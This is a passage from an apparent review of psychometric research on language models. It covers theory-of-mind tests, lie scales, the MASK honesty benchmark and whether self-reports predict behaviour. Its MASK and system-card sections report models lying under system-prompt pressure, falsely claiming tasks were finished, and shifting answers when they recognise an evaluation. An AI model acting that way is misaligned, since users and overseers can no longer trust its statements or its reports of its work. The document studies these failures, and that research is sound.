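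Hu and colleagues suggest that most positive findings concern answers and most negative findings concern computation, so both could be right. The division isn't exact, because a model that gives the wrong answer about a transparent bag also fails to match people's answers, if people get it right. Psychologists also disagree about what *f* is in people. People might apply a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from what they observe. Until psychologists agree, researchers can't fully test whether a model does the same.

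Altered items can still expose some differences in computation, as Strachan and colleagues found with stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer in every such story is no. Llama 2 scored higher than people, and GPT-4 scored lower. But only two of 349 GPT answers said that the character knew, and nearly all the errors said that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered perfectly. Further changes to the stories suggested that Llama 2 tended to answer that the character didn't know, whatever the circumstances, so the original scores had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

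Researchers can also look inside a model for representations of characters' beliefs. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues that used stories designed for single-neuron recordings in people. It found that a model's internal activations carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false. This is suggestive, but true-belief and false-belief stories also differ in simpler ways, such as whether anyone leaves the room. The evidence would be stronger if the same activations responded correctly when the story included a transparent bag or a phone call, and if changing them changed the model's answer about the character but not about where the object is.

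### Results from 41 open-weight models

In February 2026, Trott, Taylor and colleagues reported the largest of these comparisons in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested 41 models, from five families, whose trained parameters are public. Using such models prevents what Hu and colleagues call "training away", in which a company quietly updates a model after someone publishes a test it fails.

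The test consisted of 12 stories in 16 versions each. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is away or while he is there. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with a sentence about where he looks for it. The versions also vary which location comes first and which comes last. For each one, the researchers calculated

log odds = log P(starting location) − log P(final location).

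The result should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that always named the starting location would score 50%, because half of the stories involve true beliefs.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4% and the best was 74.5%, compared with 82.7% among 613 people who each completed one story. Models with ten times as many parameters were about eight percentage points more accurate. But some larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did no better than the best of the 41. Trott and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so the results don't apply to them.

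Both people and models were also more likely to name the starting location after "thinks" than after "looks for", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" when a belief is false or doubtful. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's. Exposure to language could therefore explain how people respond to the verb, but on this evidence it can't fully explain how they respond to the character's knowledge.

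### How the answers develop during training

Rivière and colleagues gave the same stories to saved copies of models from different stages of training. They compared the OLMo 2 family with the Pythia family, which was trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size performed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in their initial training.

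Even these two models relied heavily on the verb. On false-belief stories, they did better than chance when the last sentence contained "thinks" and consistently worse than chance when it contained "looks for". Late in training, the larger model suddenly became less accurate on true-belief stories with "thinks" and more accurate on false-belief stories with "looks for". A growing tendency to name the starting location would produce both changes, even if the model got no better at tracking beliefs. When the larger model was then trained further to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant, its answers improved markedly on false-belief stories with "looks for", where the verb helps least.

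The researchers also asked simpler questions, such as where the object ended up or who had moved it. The models generally learned to answer these earlier and more accurately than questions about beliefs. We would expect this if tracking beliefs depends on first tracking the situation.

Another of their tests applied one of Ullman's alterations to all 192 passages, by asking about the character who had moved the object. That character always knows where the object is, yet the 13-billion-parameter model leaned toward the starting location when the *other* character had been absent during the move. The model had apparently learned to associate a character's absence with the starting location, but not to identify reliably whose belief the absence affects.

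### From stories to games and actions

A respondent can also show an understanding of other minds by acting on it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 251 people and 2,099 model "agents" each played one of two games against a computer. The agents were repeated runs of a few models, not independent respondents.

In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The computer, playing the employer, adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini earned much less. When the researchers asked these three models to predict the employer's choice first, then selected the best reply to that prediction, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 matched people.

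Better predictions can't explain all of this improvement. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though it predicted the employer's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so part of the benefit may have come from becoming harder to predict.

Sohail and colleagues then tried to identify the reasoning behind the choices, which bears on Hu and colleagues' question about computation. They compared several mathematical descriptions of a player. In one, the player repeats choices that have worked. In another, the player uses past choices to predict what the opponent will do. In a third, the player also anticipates how their own choices will influence the opponent. The third fit people's choices best, and the researchers found signs of similar reasoning in language models, to very different degrees.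 In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to different opponents and did better than people. But a description the researchers didn't try might fit better, and a different computation inside the model could produce the same choices.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task. The model has to make Sally believe something, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, instead of answering questions about her. Six models attempted 600 such tasks, and 40 people who had passed two simple screening tasks attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform the people. Its success rate varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, although the setting doesn't affect the solution.

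Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of ordinary questions about a finished story. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it only had to answer questions. If a model answered 90% of the question sets correctly, eight times lower odds would mean succeeding at about 53% of the tasks when acting. GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms. A question-and-answer score can therefore greatly overstate how well one model can act on its knowledge of beliefs but be a fair guide for another.

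### Newer models and perfect scores

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have learned the answers. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote a new story for each of his principles. They found that reasoning models such as GPT-5, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, handled altered stories and prompts more consistently than models without such training. They could also switch off reasoning in Claude, which let them compare the same model with and without it more directly.

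De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of theory of mind. But Ullman found that GPT-3.5 lacked just this reliability when the stories were changed slightly. If we treat his results as evidence against belief tracking, we should treat success on newly written alterations as some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how new the alterations are. A model trained on many stories about transparent bags and helpful phone calls might pass another story of the same type and still fail on a kind of change that nobody has published.

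A perfect score on standard false-belief stories is now very weak evidence that a language model tracks beliefs, because a model that has only learned the usual ending will also pass almost every time. In Strachan and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all had near-perfect scores on these stories, although they differed widely on the other tests and the GPT models failed many altered stories. A low score is still evidence against belief tracking, at least if the model understands the text.

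Scoring matched stories together makes the result more informative. A respondent who always names the starting location gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong. It scores 50% if each story counts separately, but 0% if it must get both stories in a pair right to earn credit. Kosinski scored stories this second way, so his 75% for ChatGPT-4 was better evidence of belief tracking than the perfect scores other researchers reported on standard stories.

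## Inventories of honesty, deception and dark traits

A respondent that can work out what someone else believes may also be able to mislead them. Psychologists have separate instruments for this ability, the tendency to mislead people, and self-reported honesty, but discussions of "deception" in language models often treat the three as one.

### Ability, tendency and self-description

Psychologists test the ability to deceive with stories and games that involve false beliefs. In a 1992 experiment, Beate Sodian and Uta Frith asked children to keep a thief away from a sweet in a box. In one version the children could lock the box, and in another they could only tell the thief that it was locked. Either would stop him, but only the lie did so by giving him a false belief. Autistic children could usually lock the box but had much more trouble with the lie. Since they also tend to fail false-belief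 tasks, this suggests that telling the lie draws on an understanding of beliefs.

The closest equivalent for language models is Slater and colleagues' set of tasks, in which the model has to make a character named Sally believe something. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of them, which shows that it can deceive a character when told to, but not that it is inclined to deceive anyone.

Psychologists can observe people's propensity to say what they don't believe by letting them roll a die in private and paying those who report a six. If 40% of a group report a six, about 28% of those who rolled something else must have lied, though no single report proves a lie.

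*Lie scales* are meant to detect the same tendency within a questionnaire. Delroy Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR) separates *impression management*, deliberately trying to look good, from *self-deceptive enhancement*, a sincere but flattering view of oneself. Paulhus supported the distinction by showing that impression management scores depend more than self-deceptive enhancement scores on whether people answer publicly or anonymously.

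Other inventories ask people how honest or manipulative they are. The Honesty-Humility scale of the HEXACO questionnaire covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and indifference to wealth, while Machiavellianism scales cover cynicism and a willingness to manipulate. Scores on both have been linked to behavior in people. When people report their own die rolls, low scorers on Honesty-Humility report more winning rolls. Richard Christie and Florence Geis had groups of three bargain over ten dollars, which any two members could agree to split. People with high Machiavellianism scores won more of the money.

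### The assumption behind lie scales

The items on a lie scale are about small faults that almost everyone has. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from the 1960 Marlowe-Crowne scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people can truthfully agree, so psychologists suspect that anyone who claims many such virtues is trying to look good.

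How much a denial reveals depends on the ratio

P(denies the fault | faking) / P(denies the fault | honest).

Suppose that 90% of people have gossiped, that honest people admit it, and that fakers deny it 80% of the time. A denial is then .8 / .1 = 8 times as likely from a faker as from an honest person. If one job applicant in ten is faking, a denial raises the probability that the applicant is faking from 10% to 47%. Denying a second, unrelated fault that is equally common raises it to 88%.

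An honest language model that has never gossiped will always deny gossiping, so the ratio falls to .8 / 1 = .8 and the denial becomes very slight evidence of honesty. The scoring key still counts it as a sign of faking, so a model that truthfully denies a whole list of human faults gets the same score as a faker who denies them all.

Psychologists dispute the assumption even for people. In a 2015 experiment by Ingo Zettler and colleagues, people with high impression-management scores were less likely to cheat for money, which suggests that some of them really had the virtues they claimed.

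Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models Russian versions of 11 psychological inventories. Eighteen of the models had elevated scores on the Lie Scale of the Eysenck Personality Inventory. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards safe and prosocial answers.

Truthful denial is a less convincing explanation here than for a model answering as itself, because the prompt first told the model it was a human taking a questionnaire. A human who has never gossiped is implausible, so a model playing one should admit to some faults. But the prompt also asked for answers that matched the model's own views, and the models seem to have resolved this conflict in different ways. Some wrote that they had simulated a balanced person. For one questionnaire, o4-mini wrote that it had no real self to base preferences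 on and wasn't allowed to lie, so it had always chosen 1. These explanations are generated text and may be wrong, but they show that the instructions could be read in many ways.

### What could replace the assumption

Some lie-scale items do apply to models, since a chatbot makes mistakes and doesn't always admit them. Researchers could measure how often each model commits faults like these, then write a lie scale from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes some suitable measurements, such as how often a model answers a factual question wrongly when it could have abstained. If a model often does this but answers that it never does, its answer is false regardless of how common the fault is among humans.

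Even then, the model might not know how it behaves. This is similar to Paulhus's distinction between impression management and self-deception. Researchers would need a further test to tell the two apart, such as checking whether the denial disappears when the model has no reason to make a good impression.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoid assumptions about faults by comparing two sets of instructions. Nine models played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. They answered the same statements once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers calculated

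effect = average shift toward the desirable end / standard deviation of the shifts.

The shifts were consistently large when models rated statements one at a time. They were much smaller when models chose between two statements that were almost equally flattering, and these choices still largely recovered the intended profiles.

This measures how much a model can improve its image on request, not how much it does so by default. A model that already gives flattering answers when told to answer honestly has little room to shift, so it would look honest. The profile check wouldn't detect this either, because making every character more agreeable by the same amount doesn't change the correlation with the intended profiles.

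Comparing a model's effect size with that of human faking can also mislead, because the effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. An average shift of 0.3 gives an effect of 3 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5 if it is 0.6. If a model shifts all its characters alike while people vary in how they fake, the model's effect will be larger even when the average shift is the same.

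### Better-looking answers in longer questionnaires

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied only how many questions a model received at once. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and started a new conversation for each. The table gives GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

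| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction people consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. With batches of ten, the shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

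A growing tendency to agree can't explain the whole shift. GPT-4 shifted by 1.15 standard deviations on a version with only forward-keyed items and by 0.54 on one with only reverse-keyed items. Averaging the two roughly cancels out any tendency to agree and leaves a shift of about 0.85.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing that they are being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of five random questions as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions.

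This is good evidence that recognizing the questionnaire affects the answers, but it doesn't establish that the single-question answers were more honest. Several of those scores were close to the midpoint of 3, which a model might choose when it has little information. It might then give its trained self-description once it recognizes the questionnaire. We could check both sets of answers against the model's behavior, just as we can check which of a person's answers better match what their friends report.

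Salecha and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, but later studies also find that models favor socially desirable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that three models favored such answers in surveys more than human respondents did. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) finds the effect particularly strong in models trained to follow instructions. Because these studies use different designs, we can't use them to determine whether the shift has grown or shrunk since GPT-4.

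Desirable answering may also affect the honesty scales. In Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues' *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), scores derived from the BIDR and HEXACO correlated at .91 and .93 with the component shared across 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires.

### Dark traits and symptoms as model profiles

Fedorinina and colleagues also measured dark traits, aggression, anxiety and depression. They conclude that models have "coherent and relatively stable" profiles, but don't claim that models have these traits in the human sense. Qwen3 scored highest on Machiavellianism and aggression, and two GPT-5 models scored particularly high on hostility and resentment.

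Each model answered each questionnaire several times at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Scores on the personality questionnaires hardly changed, so the profiles are repeatable under this prompt. But repeatability is weak evidence of what the scores measure, because a model that always chose 1 would also have a perfectly stable profile.

Symptom scores varied more, and Fedorinina and colleagues compare this with people, whose symptoms also fluctuate more than their personalities. The similarity may come partly from their measure of stability, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Its largest value was 300% for GPT-5.4 mini, the maximum possible with nine runs, and 245% for GPT-5.5, the maximum possible with six. A scale reaches the maximum only if the model scores zero on it in every run but one.

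The models ranked similarly on different anxiety questionnaires, with correlations from .44 to .76. This is some evidence of a common attribute, but most anxiety questionnaires list only symptoms, so a model that tends to choose low numbers will score as calm on all of them. The Machiavellianism items of the Short Dark Triad, the dark-trait questionnaire in the study, are also all worded so that agreeing raises the score. Qwen3's high score could therefore reflect a general tendency to agree, the same problem that Meyer and colleagues found in other unbalanced questionnaires.

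Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism, whereas an earlier study of nine commercial models, in English and Chinese, mostly found high emotional stability. The two studies used different models and questionnaires, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to call a model neurotic on the basis of one prompt in one language.

In a smaller experiment, 15 volunteers completed the inventories and had the chatbots they normally used do the same. Each volunteer's scores on 40 scales correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients from .44 to .88. Fedorinina and colleagues take this as a sign that models partly adapt to their users. But people and chatbots may both tend to score low on severe symptoms and higher on openness, in which case anyone's scores would correlate with any chatbot's. A better test would check whether volunteers' scores correlate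 more strongly with their own chatbot's scores than with those of other volunteers' chatbots.

The study included no behavioral evidence, and these scores alone don't justify calling one model more manipulative than another. They are better evidence of how a model answers a particular questionnaire when told it is human.

### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure of lying designed for language models. Each of its roughly 1,500 scenarios gives a model a reason to say something false, such as a system prompt that asks it to protect a company's image. The paper defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true.

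To find out what the model believes, they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral conditions, using the same words each time. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. Another model reads each answer, including the one given under pressure, and records only which version of the fact the answer states. If the neutral answers are consistent, a program checks whether the answer given under pressure matches them. A model that states a falsehood it believes can still count as honest.

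Among ten prominent models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of .87) but less honest (−.60). A test that scored only whether statements were true would have rated more knowledgeable models as more honest.

The usual MASK score is the share of scenarios in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers count as much as honest ones. Suppose a model tells the truth in 40 of 100 scenarios, lies in 30, and either evades the question or has no consistent belief in the other 30. It scores 70%, although only 57% of its clear statements (40 of 70) were honest. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses.

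Smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, which could make them look more honest than larger ones. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its developers replied to a similar concern that leaving out cases without a belief gave qualitatively similar results.

Later scores range from about 42% to 96% on the leaderboard. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

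### What MASK measures in human terms

MASK is more like the die-rolling experiments than like any questionnaire, because both compare what respondents report with what they know. But people who falsely report a six keep the money, whereas a model in MASK usually makes a false statement on someone else's behalf, more like an employee who writes a misleading press release because the boss asked for one.

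The benchmark also tests only part of its definition of lying, because Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it in each response. According to Scale Labs, about 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half in the disinformation category, directly ask for the false claim. A model that complies might be lying, playing a role or writing the text it was asked for.

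Some cases are hard to classify even when the model's belief is clear. In one scenario, a user's draft states that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continues the draft. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automated detector of such failures, reports that 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms on continuation tasks were cases like this. The detector counted continuing the claim as asserting it, but MASK's judge didn't.

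*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a MASK scenario to illustrate why role-play may not be deception. The paper distinguishes a conditioned response from a deliberate attempt to change someone's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without knowing what its owner believes. One clue to whether the dog is trying to change the owner's beliefs is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical.

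Researchers could adapt this test to MASK by telling the model that its reader already knows the truth. A model trying to mislead would then have no reason to make a false statement, but a model that was playing a role or following orders might still make one.

Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that models can tell when their own statements are false. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of clear cases. This doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone, since an actor would also admit afterwards that her lines were untrue.

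Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show why a MASK score shouldn't be treated as a measure of honesty in general. The model did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models because it more readily followed system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but treated them as "low-harm". Yet in a separate automated audit, Anthropic found it somewhat more honest with users than earlier models, and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

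MASK doesn't measure the ability to deceive either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about .58 to be significant, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

MASK also doesn't cover the modesty and indifference to wealth in Honesty-Humility, or the pursuit of one's own advantage in Machiavellianism. MASK results may still be related to models' stated preferences. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes that included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest acts lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −.52 when the analysis included cases without a consistent belief. This doesn't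 validate the human honesty scales, because the models chose between outcomes instead of rating self-descriptions, but it suggests that some stated preferences may predict what a model does under pressure.

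## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

Ren and colleagues found that models with a stronger stated preference for honest acts lied less. This is criterion evidence, which could justify using a questionnaire on language models even if its factor structure doesn't hold in them. An insurer can set prices by postcode because postcodes predict claims, even though they don't measure driving skill. Similarly, if models that scored high on an agreeableness scale gave in to users more often, a developer could use the scale as a quick warning sign without assuming that models are agreeable in the human sense.

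### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues tested whether scores on three questionnaires predict what models do, using 17 models and treating each as one respondent. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 items covering hostile attitudes ("Women are too easily offended") and patronizing ones ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"). The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions about Black people's place in society. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

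To check reliability, the researchers counted how many answers stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three-quarters of most models' answers unchanged. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 144 Americans who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test stayed the same, and none of Gemma 3 1B's answers on the racism test did. Yet all of Gemma 3 1B's answers to the same racism items had stayed the same when the punctuation changed, so that check alone would have made the model look completely reliable.

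Scores on the three tests were related to one another as they are in people. Sexism correlated .47 with racism, benevolent sexism correlated .43 with valuing authority, and hostile sexism correlated −.37 with valuing fairness. With 17 models, a correlation has to exceed about .48 to be statistically significant, so none of these is convincing alone. But a tendency to agree with everything can't explain the negative correlation. Agreement raises the score on every fairness item and most hostile-sexism items, so that tendency would make the correlation more positive.

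Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behavior on tasks that resemble ordinary use, leaving out one model because it didn't follow the instructions. To test for sexism, they had each model write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women. To test for racism, they had it recommend neighborhoods to users who mentioned being white or Black. To test morality, they had it give advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance.

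None of the tests predicted behavior well. The correlations between scores and behavior were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, ranging from weak to strong. Models that gave less racist answers therefore tended to steer Black users toward poorer neighborhoods more than other models did. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

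### Problems with the behavioral measures

Some of these results may say more about the tasks than about the questionnaires. To score the letters, Jung and colleagues counted words from five groups, such as words for ability or warmth. For each stereotypically male group, they calculated

odds ratio = [*m* / (*M* − *m*)] / [*f* / (*F* − *f*)],

where *m* is the number of words from the group in the letters for men, *M* is the total number of words in those letters, and *f* and *F* are the same counts for women. For stereotypically female groups they inverted the ratio. The average of the five ratios is the model's sexism score, and 1 means no difference.

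The "communal" words, one of the female groups, include "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose a model writes the same 300-word letter for Kelly and Joseph and changes only the name and pronouns. Say the letter contains three object pronouns, twelve possessive ones and six other communal words. The program counts 21 communal words for Kelly and 9 for Joseph, which gives a ratio of (21/279) / (9/291) = 2.43. If the other four ratios are 1, the model gets a sexism score of 1.29 even though it treated the two candidates identically. The real models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns may account for a good part of their scores.

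The neighborhood task has a different problem, because a model can steer Black users toward poorer areas only if it knows which areas are poorer. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no difference between white and Black users (0.01 on an index of neighborhood advantages). In the Qwen 2.5 family, the difference rose steadily with size, from 0.86 to 3.21. Jung and colleagues found that larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism test but steer users more. Greater knowledge could explain both, since it would help a model recognize both prejudiced statements and poor neighborhoods. Scale could therefore produce a negative correlation even if scores and steering were unrelated among models of the same size. The steering would still harm users, and the questionnaire did not detect it.

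Most of the models gave advice in line with purity about equally often, which left little variation for questionnaire scores to predict. Fourteen of the 16 models gave such advice in 49% to 57% of the 44 dilemmas, a difference of fewer than four dilemmas.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires might also fail because human traits are the wrong way to describe models. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He started from 12 tendencies that researchers had already reported in models, such as agreeing too readily with users and refusing harmless requests. For each, he wrote 20 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe habits instead of feelings, for example "I provide more context and background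 than the user explicitly asked for".

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. From the 240 statements, Contreras kept 100 that loaded clearly on one of five factors. He named the factors Responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), Deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least .93, and none had a statistically significant correlation with any of the Big Five.

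To measure behavior, he wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model. In total, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on all five factors. Three AI raters (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored all 2,500 replies, except that none scored replies from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

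| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | – |

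People and AI raters largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly unrelated to the human ratings, with a mean correlation of .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). For Guardedness, noisy ratings can't explain the low correlation. The human ratings had a reliability of .62 and the questionnaire one of .975, so the correlation could have reached √(.62 × .975) = .78, but it was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

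Verbosity did better, although its confidence interval was wide (−.18 to .70). People may have judged that models with higher self-reported verbosity offered more than the user wanted, but those models' replies were hardly any longer (.12).

On Responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed more with AI ratings than with human ratings, though the difference was only just significant (p = .04, uncorrected for multiple tests). Differences in length and formatting didn't explain this, so the models may share a learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The scale would have seemed well supported if it had been checked against AI raters alone.

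The result for Guardedness is less decisive than it looks in the table, because Contreras averaged the ratings over all 20 requests and only four of them invited guarded behavior. On those four, the correlation was .35, and it was positive for each request. But the sample is small, and the same analysis gave −.42 for Responsiveness, whose ratings had a reliability of about zero.

Other evidence against the questionnaire doesn't depend on the ratings. Contreras wrote statements and scenarios about the same 12 tendencies, and both were self-reports, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (mean correlation −.07). A model's description of itself therefore depended heavily on the form of the question.

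### Personality scores and psychological tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology. Twelve models completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that most would win points and a few would lose them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and was then told that the user disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. The other tasks concerned social stereotypes and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

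About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% by chance. Among individual models, only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions significantly more often than chance (82%).

These individual results are hard to interpret because Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately. Each model's 27 runs differed in system prompt, temperature and random seed, and the analysis adjusted for the first two, which left mostly random variation between runs. If the questionnaire and the card task took place in separate conversations, unusually extraverted answers in one run would not affect the card task. We would then expect chance results even from a model with a stable personality. The researchers also pooled the models into groups, which adds differences between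 models, but again found only scattered links.

Their experiment with personas avoids this problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. Telling them to be self-controlled raised their self-regulation scores without making them reliably more cautious with the cards. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas changed the text models wrote, so personas can change behavior in other settings, but a change in questionnaire scores didn't guarantee a change in behavior on these tasks.

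### How well people's answers predict their behavior

People's questionnaire answers also predict laboratory behavior poorly. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults. Meyer and colleagues later compared language models with these same adults. The measures included questionnaires, behavioral tasks such as gambles and the same card game, and reports of real risky activities such as smoking and drug use.

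| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires with one another | .20 |
| Behavioral tasks with one another | .08 |
| Questionnaires with behavioral tasks | .06 |
| Questionnaires with reported risky activities | .13 |
| Behavioral tasks with reported risky activities | .03 |

The questionnaires' weak agreement with the tasks was not enough reason to discard them, because the tasks barely agreed with one another and the questionnaires were more closely related than the tasks to what people did outside the laboratory. Part of that advantage may be because people reported their own smoking and drug use. The questionnaires also contributed to a general factor of risk preference that was stable over time. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* gives a correlation of .85 between people's scores on this factor six months apart.

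In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that risk questionnaires and behavioral tasks correlated at about .1 or less, using data from 579,114 people. Reliability was .61 for the questionnaires and .25 for the tasks, so even if the traits they measure were perfectly correlated, the scores would correlate at only √(.61 × .25) = .39. Correcting for unreliability raises a correlation of .10 to about .26, which is still weak. For self-control, *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a similar average correlation of .10 between questionnaires and tasks that require people to control their attention and impulses.

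By this standard, Contreras's average of .09 is close to human results. But his criterion was better than a typical laboratory task, since two independent groups of raters agreed on it at .51. A closer human comparison is the agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others, which was .69 for Extraversion in Soto and John's study. This is somewhat unfair to the models, because friends and partners know a person far better than Contreras's raters knew a model from a few replies. Even so, the models' self-descriptions seem to be less informative than people's.

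The laboratory figures are a fairer standard for Han and colleagues' tasks. If a trait and a task correlate at .10, as in people, an estimate from 27 independent observations will have the right sign only about 69% of the time. Across all the links in their study, significant or not, the share in the human direction ranged from 45% for Neuroticism to 62% for Agreeableness. These shares are below 69%, but the gap is much smaller than it would be against a standard of 100%.

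Jung and colleagues studied 16 models, too few to distinguish a correlation of .10 from zero. A weak positive correlation in their sample would therefore be compatible with the human pattern, but strong negative correlations would not.

### What a weak correlation can mean

A questionnaire may fail to predict behavior because the questionnaire is flawed, as Contreras's conflicting statements and scenarios suggest, or because the behavioral measure is flawed, as with the pronouns in the reference letters. Behavioral measures can be flawed in research on people too. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a behavioral task predicted related outcomes less well than questionnaires did, and a questionnaire completed by teachers predicted them best.

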